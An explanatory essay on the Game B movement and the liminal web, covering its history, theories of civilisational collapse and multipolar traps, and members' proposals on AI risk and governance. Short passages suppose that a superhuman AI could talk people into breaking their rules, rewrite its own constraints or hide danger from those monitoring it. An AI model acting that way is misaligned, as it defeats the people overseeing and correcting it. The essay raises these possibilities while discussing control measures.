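# Game B and the Liminal Web: Civilisational Redesign and AI

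## What are Game B and the liminal web, and where did they come from?

Game B is a loose movement whose members think that present civilisation is destroying itself through competition and want a cooperative one to replace it. They call the present order Game A and the civilisation they hope for Game B, which is also the movement's name. The movement began in 2012, when Jim Rutt, a retired technology executive, and a few friends organised meetings in Staunton, Virginia. A wider network of podcasters, writers and small institutions, called the liminal web, grew up around these ideas. Its best-known thinker on artificial intelligence (AI) is Daniel Schmachtenberger, who seems to have become involved only after the original group broke up.

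### Game A and Game B

*A Journey to GameB*, a free online course that draws on an essay by Rutt, defines Game A as the status quo of Western civilisation and Game B as whatever comes next. The course says Game B should organise itself, take the form of a network, have no centre, and be "metastable", meaning that it keeps adapting yet stays recognisably the same civilisation for a few hundred years or more. It should also give everyone a life of autonomy and dignity, and make honesty something better than "the strategy of a sucker". At maturity, it would include hundreds of millions of people. The course's own "extremely crude" estimate is that this would happen around 2090, if no great collapse comes first.

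Members resist defining Game B any further, partly on principle. Rowson (2026), a chess grandmaster and writer who appeared on Rutt's podcast four times, copied several descriptions from the movement's wiki into his obituary of Rutt. In one, Game B is a "memetic tag", roughly a label under which many separate projects can find each other. In another, it is the capacity to "navigate complexity without resorting to complicated systems". The distinction between complex and complicated comes from complexity science, the study of how order arises from many interacting parts. A complicated system, such as an engine, is designed with a fixed job for each part, while the parts of a complex system, such as a forest, keep adapting to one another.

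Jordan Hall, the technology entrepreneur who founded the movement with Rutt, has little faith in any such formula. In Denizen's *Game B with Jim Rutt and Jordan Hall*, a podcast interview with both men, he warned that a definition misleads anyone who wants to stop thinking. He added that neither he nor Rutt had contributed to the wiki. Rutt thought the vagueness was healthy while people were still exploring. But without an agreed definition, outsiders can hardly tell whether a given community or business has come any closer to Game B. Newcomers struggled with the vagueness too. Laurenson (2026), in *RIP Jim Rutt (1953-2026), and Thoughts On Philanthropy And Culture-Building*, recalled that she met Rutt at a Game B dinner in 2013 and often found the talk so abstract that it exasperated her.

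Hall is more concrete about where Game A came from. He starts with the anthropologist Robin Dunbar, who argued that a person can keep track of only about 150 others, and that bands of foragers tended to split as they neared that size. Hall then turns to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by cheating, whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off if both cheat than if both cooperate. Two people who play only once should therefore cheat, but if they expect to meet again and again, they can do better with "tit for tat", which means cooperating first and then copying the other's last move. Cooperation holds in a band of 150 because everyone keeps meeting everyone, but in a larger group people lose track of who did what and begin to gain by cheating.

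In Hall's account to Denizen, Game A is how farming societies got past this limit. They built formal hierarchies that turned people into something like social insects, which let them grow far beyond 150. Bigger societies then overran their smaller neighbours and fell into arms races with each other. Hall thinks every society of this type eventually collapses, and that Game B must find a way to grow without the hierarchy or the collapse. The game theory gives a fair reason why large societies need courts and police, which is also how the interviewer, Jenny Stefanotti, read it. But it doesn't show that these societies must destroy themselves, so Hall needs a separate argument for that.

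Rutt did not think Game B was bound to win. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Bonus*, a questioner asked him whether Game B was simply what Game A would evolve into. He agreed that it might be, but said the present order could also become an authoritarian state capitalism, with China as his example, or a new feudalism in which a few rich people control everyone else through money. He also feared a religious dark age and chaos. He called Game B the "fifth attractor" (an attractor is a state towards which a system tends to settle) and said people would have to fight for it.

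### From a political party to a new civilisation

Rutt dated his doubts about the system to 1994, when he was chief technology officer of a multinational publisher and, as he put it, in the belly of Game A. He went on to run Network Solutions, an internet company that sold for $15 billion in 2000, according to Life Itself's biographical interview *Jim Rutt*. From 2002 he worked with the Santa Fe Institute, a centre for complexity science in New Mexico, and he chaired it from 2009 to 2012. He learned from complexity science how poorly anyone can predict a society, which is somewhat at odds with the plan to redesign one. Game B members still argue over whether "design" is the right word, and some prefer "garden" or "grow".

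Hall was a young trustee of the same institute. After a trustees' meeting in about 2008, he and Rutt talked for three or four hours and found they saw things in much the same way. They kept talking now and then for several years. In 2012 Rutt wrote up these conversations and his own thinking in a 64-page paper that members call the "Rutt Doc". He described it to Denizen as "a brain dump of ideas", part diagnosis and part remedy. Hall received it first. The handful of people who liked it set up an online group, and in September 2012 eight or nine of them flew to Virginia for the first Staunton meeting.

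They decided to start a political party, though by Rutt's account they knew nothing about how parties worked. The Emancipation Party launched in late 2012 with 25 or 30 core members, a website, a platform and a membership scheme that turned out to be too complicated. The platform's reforms, about ten in all, included a "citizenship wage", or universal basic income (a regular payment to every citizen), a new monetary system, radical transparency in public life and an end to the war on drugs. In hindsight, Rutt gave the ideas an A+ but called it naive to think that ten reforms could fix the nation-state and late capitalism.

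Game B began as a broader cultural effort to bring people to the party, which is how Hall sketched it on a whiteboard in the Staunton office. The core group met about five times, roughly every six weeks, and over those months Game B became the main project. Members concluded that changing laws would not be enough. They believed institutions could no longer keep up with technological change or the planet's approaching limits, and that no party could fix this by winning seats. They now aimed for a new "civilization-level social operating system", meaning all the arrangements by which a society feeds, governs and educates itself. Eventually only Rutt and a few others still cared about the party. This shift is probably why Rutt elsewhere dated Game B to 2013, a year after the first meeting.

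### The break-up

The group's larger aim did not keep it united. Some members were adapting Reddit's source code into a platform of their own, while others looked for philanthropic money. The online community, a hundred people at most, pursued different goals and then fell into what Rutt called "rancor and argument".

The quarrel was about where change has to start. One camp wanted to design new institutions, while the other wanted people to work on themselves using what members call psychotechnologies. The word usually covers meditation, yoga, psychotherapy, psychedelic drugs and perhaps one day brain implants. Hall defines it more widely, as anything people make that changes the setting in which a mind develops, including writing and accounting. Rutt leaned towards institutions and admitted to having been "somewhat myopic" about the rest. Hall arrived with the same bias, because institutions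 were his strength and the idea of changing himself scared him. But he thought the other side had a point, and he was frustrated that people took militant positions and could no longer work together.

Rutt later thought the fight foolish. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Currents 056*, he described it as ugly and nearly fatal to the movement, and said that he and Hall had both since concluded that people and institutions have to change together. Institutions consist of people, so more capable people can run better ones. Schools and communities also shape what people are capable of, and very few people can change how they live while everything around them stays the same.

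The group had also failed in a more basic way, by never discussing how to govern itself. Its members assumed that governance would emerge, but it did not. Stefanotti suggested to Rutt that scattering may have been the right form of governance for so large a project, since nobody should expect everyone to agree on a new civilisation, and he called this wise. That is a generous reading, because members claim that Game B's great advantage over Game A will be collective intelligence, the ability of a group to think and decide well together, and here a hundred well-disposed people could not manage it. Volunteer groups often break up, so this one failure is weak evidence against the claim, but Rutt himself saw the irony. This history comes from Rutt and Hall, looking back years later, and the camp that put personal change first may remember it differently.

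Rutt ended the movement with the words "Spore mode, people." He was asking members to carry what they had learned into the world, much as ferns and fungi spread by spores, which can lie in the ground for decades until conditions suit them. Neither founder gave an exact date, but in 2014 Rutt opened a Facebook group as a meeting point for veterans of the old movement, so it had ended by then.

Hall kept working on the theory. During the last Staunton meetings, Rutt had asked him to lead a research project called Deep Code to work out what Game A is and how it behaves. The project persuaded Hall that Game A was like a ship that was heading for an iceberg and would not turn, and that the task was to build lifeboats. In San Diego, at some point between 2013 and 2018, he began working with Schmachtenberger and the philosopher Forrest Landry, who had reached much the same conclusions independently.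 Hall recalled that Schmachtenberger was not using the language of complexity when they met, and that the three of them spent a long time building a common vocabulary. No source gives the year in which Schmachtenberger joined. By Hall's account, Schmachtenberger joined in this second phase, so it is misleading to count him among the founders of Game B, as people often do, although much of the theory now associated with the name took shape in those conversations.

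### The revival and Rutt's death

Rutt dated the revival to 2018 and Hall to perhaps a year earlier. Neither had planned it. Hall thought that the biologist Bret Weinstein, who had been close to the early group, helped to spread the term by mentioning it on Joe Rogan's popular podcast. People who searched for it found Rutt's Facebook group, which until then had received about one post a month. The group soon had several thousand members, with 18 or 20 subgroups on subjects such as parenting and education. Rutt started his own podcast, The Jim Rutt Show, in June 2019. In an episode that November, Hall marvelled that he had spoken to almost none of the people discussing Game B on Twitter, and that what they were doing was good.

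Hall later became less enthusiastic. By the time of the Denizen interview, he was complaining that "grifters" had seen marketing value in the term and turned it into something like pop music, and he said he had essentially no connection with the popular movement. Rutt stayed involved, putting his effort into the Facebook groups and into proto-Bs, small communities that would try to live by Game B principles. He teased Hall for not following what the newcomers wrote. He was also executive producer of the 2021 film *An Initiation to Game~B*.

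It is hard to say how big the movement became, because the available figures measure different things. According to the online course, at least a thousand people had "raised their hands" by January 2020. A few months later Rutt spoke of a few tens of thousands, and hoped that the shock of the pandemic would raise that to a few hundred thousand within 90 days. Nothing suggests that this growth happened.

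Rutt learned in late 2025 that he had brain cancer. Life Itself's *In Memoriam Jim Rutt* reports that in March 2026 he cheerfully told an interviewer he had about six months left and plenty to do. He died on 27 May, aged 72, having worked on a book about Game B until the end. A friend who commented under Rowson's obituary had seen part of a series of essays earlier in the year, thought they made the whole subject clearer, and hoped the family would release whatever existed. Neither the book nor the essays seem to have been published in finished form by December 2026, which is a loss for a movement that many people find hard to define.

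### The liminal web

By then Game B was part of a wider subculture. Lightfoot (2021), in *The Liminal Web*, set out to map this subculture, which he found he had "unofficially joined". He counted both creators and their audiences as members, and his half-joking test for membership was that at least thirty per cent of the intellectual media you consume comes from these people. "Liminal" means on a threshold. According to Second Renaissance, a project that catalogues the field, he chose the word because everyone in the network is trying to help a new culture into being while easing the old one out. Second Renaissance's catalogue entry, *The Liminal Web*, dates the map to November 2021 and its revision to April 2023.

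The name "liminal web" came late. JonahW's forum essay *The Liminal Web: A Technological View* dates the network's growth to between 2015 and 2020, around a handful of podcasts and YouTube channels, including Rutt's. Video calls had just become good enough for strangers to hold a serious conversation, and then the lockdowns of 2020 left many people with few other ways to talk. Members often talk about "sensemaking", which means working out what is true and what matters in confusing situations. They share this interest with the rationalists, the online community around the site LessWrong. *The Sense-Making Web*, which compares the two scenes, credits the sensemakers with understanding spirituality and narrative better and making better use of recorded conversation.

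Two of the channels did much to shape the network. The journalist David Fuller and the writer Alexander Beiner ran Rebel Wisdom from 2017 to 2022, publishing filmed interviews and holding group calls and meetings in London. Peter Limberg opened The Stoa early in the pandemic as a place where anyone could join a video call and talk about what mattered most at that moment. Limberg coined the phrase "Game A fundamentalist" for people who wanted life to go back to normal after COVID-19, and Rutt liked it so much that the two recorded a joint episode. Schmachtenberger appeared at The Stoa as a "sensemaker in residence". *The Digital Porch*, The Stoa's record of his first session, shows the kind of question people raised there, such as how to get better at Game A's games of power while staying committed to Game B.

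Rutt also kept a yearly budget for what he called "microgrants", small gifts to people whose work in the liminal web he thought worthwhile. He gave them on condition that the source stayed secret. Laurenson received one in 2024 and felt free to mention it only after Rutt's death.

Members have always been uneasy with the label. Limberg, Lightfoot and others held a "death ritual" for the liminal web, hoping it would live on in a less fixed form. Rowson and four other regulars asked in a podcast episode, *What Good Is Conversation?*, whether sorting these people into groups was useful. A systems thinker who reposted the opening of Lightfoot's essay found much of what was on the map facile, insincere or dangerous, though he admitted he might be jealous.

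### Wilber, Freinacht and Teilhard

Three older bodies of thought recur in the network. The first comes from the American writer Ken Wilber, who tried in *Sex, Ecology, Spirituality* (1995) and later books to fit all knowledge into one "integral" map. The map has four quarters, for the inside and outside of the individual and of the group, and a series of stages through which people and cultures develop. According to Hall, Schmachtenberger came out of integral circles. Emerge, a neighbouring network with its own podcast, describes many of its thinkers as "Post-Integral", which suggests they learned from Wilber and moved on. Wilber also insisted that inner and outer change belong together, and Rutt and Hall ended up very close to that view after their quarrel, whether or not they took it from him.

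Hanzi Freinacht is the pen name of Daniel Görtz and Emil Ejner Friis. Their book *The Listening Society* (2017) sets out a political metamodernism, an attempt to recover the modern hope of progress while keeping in mind the postmodern reasons for doubting it. Görtz and Friis want the welfare state to support citizens' psychological growth as it already supports their health. Readers often reach Freinacht through Wilber. One computer-science teacher described that route in the discussion under JonahW's essay, and added that nobody he met in person used this vocabulary or cared much about it.

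The noosphere is the oldest of these ideas. Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and palaeontologist, argued in *The Phenomenon of Man* (1955) that thought forms a layer around the Earth, as life does, and that this layer is drawing together towards a final unity. Lightfoot calls the liminal web a "noospheric relay", though he seems to use the word more for effect than to invoke Teilhard's doctrine. Teilhard is the only one of the three whose scheme included thinking machines. In a 1947 essay he welcomed the first electronic computers as an extension of humanity's shared brain. When Hall and Rutt discussed AI on The Jim Rutt Show in 2019, they talked about an arms race rather than any of these ideas.

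## Why do they think civilisation is destroying itself, and what does AI add?

Hall and Rutt saw the arms race they discussed in 2019 as the latest form of a problem as old as farming. Hall doesn't quantify his idea that cooperation fails once groups outgrow about 150 people, but a worked example shows how it could happen.

### Why cheating pays among strangers

In the prisoner's dilemma with its usual textbook scores, two players who cooperate earn 3 points each, and two who cheat earn 1 each. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 5 and the victim gets 0. Suppose one player uses tit for tat, and after every round there is a fixed chance, w, that the two will meet again. An opponent who always cooperates can then expect 3/(1 − w) points in total. An opponent who always cheats gets 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 5 + w/(1 − w).

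| Chance of meeting again | Always cooperate | Always cheat |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 30 | 14 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 5.1 |

Hall's band of 150 belongs in the top row, and a city of strangers belongs nearer the bottom. This explains why people cheat, but a society can tolerate a lot of cheating. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 8*, from the summer of 2019, Hall gives three reasons he thinks every Game A society eventually collapses.

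The first is cheating from within. A large society controls it with formal rules, a complicated system for managing people, who are complex. Families and factions find gaps in the rules, officials add more rules, and these open new gaps. Hall thinks Chinese dynasties typically had three or four generations of good order before a group of insiders, such as the palace eunuchs, learned to exploit the system.

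The second comes from Joseph Tainter's book *The Collapse of Complex Societies*. As a society solves its problems, it takes on machinery and specialists that cost more and more to maintain, while the resources that are easiest to get run out. Hall's example is oil. People in nineteenth-century Pennsylvania could get it with a shovel and a bucket, but now it takes deep-sea rigs, tankers and a navy to protect them.

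The third is competition from outside rivals, who can copy a society's inventions with less effort than it took to develop them, as the Germanic peoples on Rome's border did.

Earlier collapses were regional, and much of what people had learned survived elsewhere. Hall thinks exponential technology, whose power keeps multiplying, has ruled out recovering this way. The whole world is now part of one system, and small groups can do enormous damage. He guesses that pre-industrial farming would feed about one billion of the world's eight billion people.

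Hall warned listeners that much of this was rough and a sizeable part was probably wrong. His historical cases are hard to use as evidence because he picked societies that had already fallen. His theory also sets no general time limit, so it can fit a state that lasts 50 years or 1,000. He did set a limit for China, whose social credit scheme scores people's conduct. He saw the scheme as a last attempt to control human complexity with ever finer rules, and said the country had about seven years left. That period ended in 2026, and the Chinese state has not collapsed.

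### Does the argument depend on the number 150?

Dunbar got his number by plotting the size of primates' social groups against the size of their neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, and extending the line to humans. Lindenfors, Wartel and Lind (2021), in *'Dunbar's number' deconstructed*, repeated the exercise with larger datasets and newer statistics. Their estimates of the average human group size were 69 to 109 people with one family of methods and 16 to 42 with another, but the 95% confidence intervals were much wider, at 4 to 520 and 2 to 336 respectively. They concluded that it was futile to name any one number. They also noted that the method estimates an average, although people usually quote the result as a maximum.

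Dunbar replied in The Conversation's *Dunbar's number* that the Stockholm team had used the wrong kind of regression, one that makes the line too flat when the brain measurements are imprecise. He wrote that, on the same data, their method gives a group size of 71 and his gives 158. The team answered in *Why we dispute Dunbar's number*, also in The Conversation, that on their data his method gives about 290, or about 404 if the analysis covers only monkeys and apes. In *The social brain hypothesis* (2024), Dunbar still calls the link between group size and the neocortex "extremely robust".

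Direct counts of people's contacts, from Christmas card lists to phone records, support him better. *Structure and function in human and primate social networks* brings together studies in which the average network ranges from 78 to 250 people, with an overall mean of about 154. This makes 150 a reasonable guess at the size of an ordinary person's social circle, but it doesn't show that trust breaks down above that number.

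Hall's argument doesn't need the threshold of 150. The game above depends only on the chance of meeting again, and strangers are plainly harder to keep track of than neighbours. The dispute matters more for the movement's practical plans, because Rutt told Denizen that communities on the ground should have between Dunbar's number and ten times that many members.

Laws are a bigger problem for Hall. Suppose a court catches half of all cheats and fines each one it catches 5 points. Cheating a cooperator then earns 2.5 points on average, less than the 3 from cooperating. Cheating another cheat loses 1.5 points on average, which is worse than the 0 from cooperating with a cheat. Cooperating is therefore the better choice even between people who will never meet again. Credit records and customer reviews also help by letting strangers see how someone has behaved before.

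Hall answers that people can corrupt the court too. In his view, a society falls either to cheating or to the institutions it builds to stop cheating, and nobody can rebuild those institutions while they are running. The last claim is too strong. Britain, for instance, replaced patronage with competitive examinations for most civil service posts in the later nineteenth century without collapsing first. Hall gives good reasons to expect constant pressure on courts and regulators, but his theory can't settle in advance whether they decay faster than people can repair them, because that depends on the society.

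### Generator functions and the multipolar trap

Schmachtenberger reaches a similar conclusion without relying on Dunbar. He looks for what he calls generator functions, underlying causes that keep producing new catastrophic risks even if people remove the existing ones. His best-known claim is that rivalry multiplied by exponential technology destroys itself. Since nobody can uninvent the technology, he concludes that the rivalry has to end.

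Schmachtenberger used a thought experiment about the plough as one step of his argument in The Great Simplification's *Artificial Intelligence and the Superorganism* (2023), a podcast conversation with its host, Nate Hagens, who teaches about energy and the economy. In it, some early peoples revere the buffalo and will not castrate and whip one to make it pull a plough. Their neighbours do, and they grow more food, have more children and win the wars. A technology that gives an advantage therefore becomes "obligate", meaning that people must adopt it, or something comparable, or lose to those who do. Schmachtenberger thinks the cultures that planned seven generations ahead lost in this way, and that their defeat is not evidence of how well they lived.

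He calls this a multipolar trap. Competition pushes each party into a harmful action that none of them wants, as in a prisoner's dilemma with many players. His modern example is the price of raw materials. If a company paid the full cost of producing its copper without pollution or depletion, it would have to charge so much that it would lose its customers to companies that did not. He says no company can pay the full cost unless every company has to.

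People have long wiped out species and ruined their soil, but for most of history they lacked the power to harm the whole biosphere. Industrial technology gave them that power, and Schmachtenberger argues that the winners are now wearing out the systems that they too need to survive.

A second cause, which comes up throughout the conversation, is that people have become very good at achieving goals without getting any better at choosing them. He imagines an agency whose budget depends on how many hungry people it feeds. Its staff are neither wicked nor careless, but they can raise that number by using fertilisers and pesticides that ruin topsoil and kill pollinators, and they lose their funding if they refuse.

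Schmachtenberger also gives an example of a trap that people escaped. Without a Sabbath, he says, some people would work seven days a week and get ahead, and everyone else would have to do the same. A strict religious law against working on that day frees them all to rest. Like the fines in the game, this law illustrates how a rule that binds everyone can change people's incentives. He must therefore explain why today's traps are harder to escape, and his reason is that no authority has power over rival states the way religious law had power over a village.

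### Two meanings of "metacrisis"

Members call the whole predicament the metacrisis. NonZeroSumJames's *What Is the Meta-Crisis?* distinguishes this from the "polycrisis", a set of connected threats that includes climate change, pandemics and nuclear war. It defines the metacrisis as the single, vast failure of coordination underlying those threats. Schmachtenberger uses the term similarly.

Rowson, who wrote about the metacrisis in his essay "Tasting the Pickle" and later discussed it with Rutt, gives the word a more inward meaning. He thinks the visible crises grow out of how people perceive, understand and value the world. Perspectiva, the London charity he co-founded, therefore works on what it calls "systems, souls and society", and treats education, culture and spiritual life as part of the problem. If the trouble is mainly one of incentives, a well-designed treaty could help a great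 deal without any change in people's values, but if Rowson is right, people whose values hadn't changed would soon find a way round it.

The two versions overlap, since Schmachtenberger talks about wisdom almost as much as about incentives, and the disagreement resembles the old quarrel at Staunton over people and institutions. Schmachtenberger's version is easier to check, because anyone can see whether a particular race continued or stopped, while it is hard to say what would count as evidence that a civilisation had misperceived reality.

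### What AI adds

In the 2023 conversation, Hagens described the economy as a "superorganism". He argues that families, companies and states organise themselves around profit. Profit requires energy, materials and technology, and people leave decisions about all three to the market, whose prices omit most of the damage. The result resembles a single energy-consuming creature that nobody steers. Hagens adds that banks create money when they lend but do not create the interest that borrowers owe, so the economy has to keep growing. That last step is doubtful, because banks spend much of the interest they receive, and borrowers can earn that money back.

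Hagens fears that AI works like the turbo button in a video game. It makes everything more efficient, and he expects efficiency to increase energy use. This is the Jevons paradox, named after a nineteenth-century economist who noticed that better steam engines led people to burn more coal. As evidence, The Great Simplification cites Hagens's figures, which show energy efficiency rising by 36% since 1990 and energy use rising by 63%. These figures are weaker evidence than they look. If efficiency means output per unit of energy, output must have grown by about 120%, and producing that much without the efficiency gains would have increased energy use by 120% too. The figures therefore support Hagens only if efficiency caused most of the growth in output, and population and incomes were also rising for other reasons.

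Schmachtenberger makes a broader case, treating AI mainly as something that speeds up all the other risks. He defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and wisdom as a grasp of the whole that includes knowing what not to do. AI greatly increases intelligence but does not by itself increase wisdom. In his example, researchers use AI on genetic data to cure cancer, and the same tools eventually help many more people make biological weapons. He also pointed to the pace of adoption, recalling that OpenAI's language models reached 100 million users in about six weeks. Competitors rushed out their own models and other companies built businesses on them, which made the technology very hard to withdraw.

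AI can also speed up work on vaccines and clean energy, and Schmachtenberger agrees that it is very promising. He expects the harm to outweigh the benefits because it is easier to reach a goal than to make sure that reaching it damages nothing else. The people who build a technology aim at a benefit they can measure, while its side effects fall on others, often later, and nobody is looking for them. This is a good reason for caution, but side effects can also be good. The American military built GPS for its own forces, and it now guides ambulances. His argument therefore depends on catastrophes that nobody can undo, since one of those could outweigh any number of benefits. The weapons example supports it far better than his complaints about progress in general do.

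He also changes the usual question about alignment, which is how to make an AI system's aims fit what people want or value. People often ask it about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a future system about as capable as humans at almost every task. If Schmachtenberger and Hagens are right, the economy is already misaligned, because it is very effective at meeting narrow goals but is wearing out the planet it depends on. It also determines which AI systems get built, so a system could do exactly what its owners ask and still make matters worse. Schmachtenberger's example is Facebook, which he thinks could have used the same technology to help people understand each other if it had not needed to sell their attention to advertisers. He calls himself a techno-optimist, provided that something other than the superorganism directs the technology.

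The comparison between an economy and a misaligned machine has limits, because voters and courts can change what is profitable for companies, as they have with child labour and leaded petrol. Still, the comparison shows a gap in any plan that only makes AI obedient.

### The third attractor and the fifth

Schmachtenberger thinks present trends lead towards one of two stable outcomes. If powerful technology spreads and nobody controls it, somebody eventually causes a catastrophe. If a government or company gains enough control to prevent that, it will probably have enough to rule everyone else for good. He calls the alternative the third attractor. It would need agreements strong enough to stop races between companies and between states, and a way to hold their enforcers accountable. He told Hagens that it would also need an economy that does not have to grow exponentially.

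Rutt called his good outcome the fifth attractor because he counted four ways to fail, not two. The third attractor describes a balance of power for the whole world, whereas Rutt wanted people to start with small communities that others would choose to join. In the 2019 conversation on The Jim Rutt Show, he asked Hall how 150 hippies were supposed to gain control of the energy that eight billion people use before everything fell apart. Hall thought 1,500 to 3,000 people might be enough to start. They would build a complete small town with its own children, old people, food and power, earn money by selling valuable products to Game A, and let others copy the model. He compared its possible growth to that of early Christianity.

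If, as in the story of the plough, communities that hold back from harmful technology always lose to those that don't, Game B should lose too. To win, it would have to be both more restrained and more effective than its rivals. Members expect their superior collective intelligence to make them more effective, so the strategy depends on an advantage that nobody has yet demonstrated at scale.

### Is ruin inevitable?

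Competitors can hold back, and have stopped some dangerous races. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Every country eventually joined, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering. The world's stock of nuclear warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000.

These precedents also suggest why AI may be harder. Manufacturers had substitutes for the ozone-destroying chemicals, and the treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out, so countries soon gained more by joining than by refusing. The nuclear powers gave up warheads they could spare and kept enough to destroy each other. The least comforting precedent is the 1972 convention that banned biological weapons but set up no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran a huge secret programme. An AI company that agreed to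 stop would be giving up something far more profitable than a refrigerant, and its rivals might find it hard to check that it had stopped.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows how much the checking matters, using a model of two firms that keep improving a technology until each decides to stop for good. Each improvement raises a firm's profits and prolongs the risk of a disaster that would wipe out both firms, and the risk ends only when both have stopped. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, they do not race forever, provided that the danger eventually outweighs the extra profit. At that point either firm is willing to stop first, because it knows that the other will see this and stop too. If each firm is slow enough to learn that the other has stopped, however, they can get stuck in a race that continues until the disaster comes. This is certain to happen if each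 thinks it too likely that the other will never stop.

The multipolar trap is therefore real in this model, but people can escape it with fast, reliable monitoring and enough trust. They may still escape too late, because the firms consider only their own profits and may not stop until the risk is much larger than the public would accept.

Fudenberg and Koh recount that in January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. "I think so," he replied. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed that this would be better for the world, but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. If both men meant what they said, they are in the kind of trap Schmachtenberger describes, and they can see roughly how they could get out of it.

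Schmachtenberger's defenders can still argue that one escape is not enough. If generator functions keep producing new races, people have to stop every one of them. Even with a 95% chance of stopping each race, their chance of stopping 20 in a row is only about 36%. That calculation assumes that people learn nothing from one race to the next, and the ozone treaty offers some evidence for both sides. Many of the chemicals that industry adopted to save the ozone layer turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, which is the kind of side effect Schmachtenberger warns about. But in Kigali in 2016, governments extended the same treaty to phase those down too.

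## What do its members think should be done about AI?

Most people in the movement share Schmachtenberger's fear that AI speeds up every other danger, but they disagree about what to do. Rutt wanted engineers to keep working while somebody repaired the government. Hall, who has become a Christian, thinks the job belongs to something like a church. Landry argues that nobody can keep a fully general AI safe for long, however well they design it. The cognitive scientist John Vervaeke hopes that people can raise AI systems to be wise, and a monastery in Vermont has tried to make the people who build them wiser.

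### Rutt's list

In *EP 327* of his podcast, Rutt traced his interest to a 2009 argument in San Jose with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that a superhuman AI would kill everyone. As a telephone hacker in the 1970s, Rutt had found it very easy to talk people into breaking their own rules. He told Yudkowsky that a clever machine could do the same, and so would not need to hack into anything.

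In March 2024, Jim Rutt described nine AI risks in *EP 231* of The Jim Rutt Show. At the top of his list was runaway superintelligence, in which a machine slightly cleverer than people designs a better successor, which designs a better one still, perhaps within days. He thought rules against harming people would not help, because such a machine could rewrite them. Rutt had never heard a convincing plan for surviving this, so he wanted the public to keep paying for safety research.

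Rutt thought misuse was a nearer danger. He pointed to China's surveillance system, to propaganda tailored to each voter, and to a fraud in which an accountant sent millions to thieves after a video call with a fake version of his boss. Companies try to stop their models from helping anyone make a biological weapon, but he thought a determined person could split the question into parts that each look harmless.

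Other risks on the list were slower. Rutt expected AI to widen inequality even if it did not reduce the number of jobs, and to fill the internet with a "flood of sludge". He also thought people would lose skills without noticing. People who leave all their sums to a calculator, for example, lose the ability to judge whether a number is roughly right. He thought a major disaster was most likely to come from people becoming less able to tell what is true, because the United States would have to face that problem with a constitution written in 1787 for about three million people. He saw little hope of dealing with the other risks on the list without better government.

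The last item was Game A itself. Rutt guessed that it would destroy itself in perhaps 60 years, or 30 if AI doubled the pace. The calculation shows only how he thought about the problem.

Some of this is now out of date. Rutt expected AGI in 10 to 20 years, and noted that ChatGPT could not reliably multiply four-digit numbers. By late 2026, AI systems were proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations, and 20 years looks too long. In October 2025 Rutt said that the best models had begun that August to reason about scientific theory like an average doctoral student, and that no earlier model had come close. In 2024 he had found that ChatGPT made him three times faster at writing software, and The Jim Rutt Show's notes for one of his last episodes, in 2026, mention gains of seven to ten times.

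### Open models and a priesthood

Rutt leaned towards open-source AI, which anyone can inspect and run, because he distrusted small closed organisations, whether the Chinese army or America's National Security Agency. This gave him an unusual reason to sign the March 2023 open letter asking companies to stop training their most powerful models for six months. He told Landry that he did not expect a pause, but that one could let open models catch up. His preference for open models is hard to reconcile with his fear of misuse, since nobody can recall a model once people have copied it, and users can remove its safeguards. He admitted that the question was unsettled.

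He also signed the 2023 statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. But he disagreed about what to do with Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky. Soares wants a treaty under which an international body would monitor specialised AI chips and prevent larger training runs. Anyone with more than about eight H100s (a powerful Nvidia chip) in one place would have to show what they were doing with them.

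Rutt tentatively called campaigning for a treaty a mistake. He thought a treaty would probably fail, because companies are racing for money and states for military power, and each race drives the other. He also thought the campaign would take attention that should go to misuse of AI. Soares replied that politicians who grasp how powerful AI could become start to worry about both dangers.

Rutt's alternative was a "priesthood of the power supply". Its members would supervise every power source of a megawatt or more, and the electricity going into any site with more than eight H100 chips. If they thought someone at a site was doing something dangerous, they could use secret codes to cut its data connections and then, if necessary, the power to a region or the whole world. AI companies could keep competing, which Rutt thought would make the plan easier to accept.

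Rutt's plan has most of the problems he saw in the treaty. He said that many Americans would regard limits on chips as tyranny, but his priests would watch equally small sites and could black out a continent. They would also have to recognise the danger in time, and a superhuman AI might hide it. Rutt granted that his plan would be almost as hard to agree on as the treaty.

In June 2025 Rutt became chairman of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, which aims to build a conscious computer. He acknowledged that doing this badly could bring disaster closer. His own project was a very simple artificial white-tailed deer. In *EP 332 Worldviews*, from February 2026, he said that humans might be the only general intelligence in the universe, and that he wanted to protect their chance of bringing the rest of it to life. He thought AI might be a third great transition, after language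 and science, which is probably part of why he wanted to steer it rather than stop it. After his death, Life Itself announced that it would release a last conversation with him about AI, existential risk and why humans have found no sign of aliens.

### Hall: only something with a soul

Hall was known in the movement for two earlier ideas. The "Blue Church" is his name for the mass media, universities and expert bodies that, in his view, told people in the twentieth-century West what to believe. "Sovereignty" is his word for a person's ability to take in what is happening and respond responsibly, without being overwhelmed. Both ideas reappear in his argument about AI, which he made after he was baptised.

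Early in 2025, in The Jim Rutt Show's *EP 284*, Hall argued that the commons should govern AI, rather than the state or the market, the two options people argue about. In his account, the commons is what remains of something older, the shared practices and sense of the sacred that once held people together, and he thinks the proper name for that older thing is the church.

Hall then distinguishes a community from a society. A community has a soul, an organising principle that makes its members into a whole, while a society is a collection of people held together by procedures. His examples are a café whose owner knows everybody and a Manhattan Starbucks where a stranger writes your name on a cup. Hall argues that aligning an AI system means fitting it to something that has a soul, so people can align it with a person and, in principle, with a community, but not with "humanity", which is an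 abstraction.

If the state and the market stay in charge, Hall expects power to concentrate among the few people closest to the most capable AI, who will drop every value that slows them down. Rutt called this neofeudalism. Hall thought it would be worse than feudalism, because a medieval king at least owed duties to God and to his peasants.

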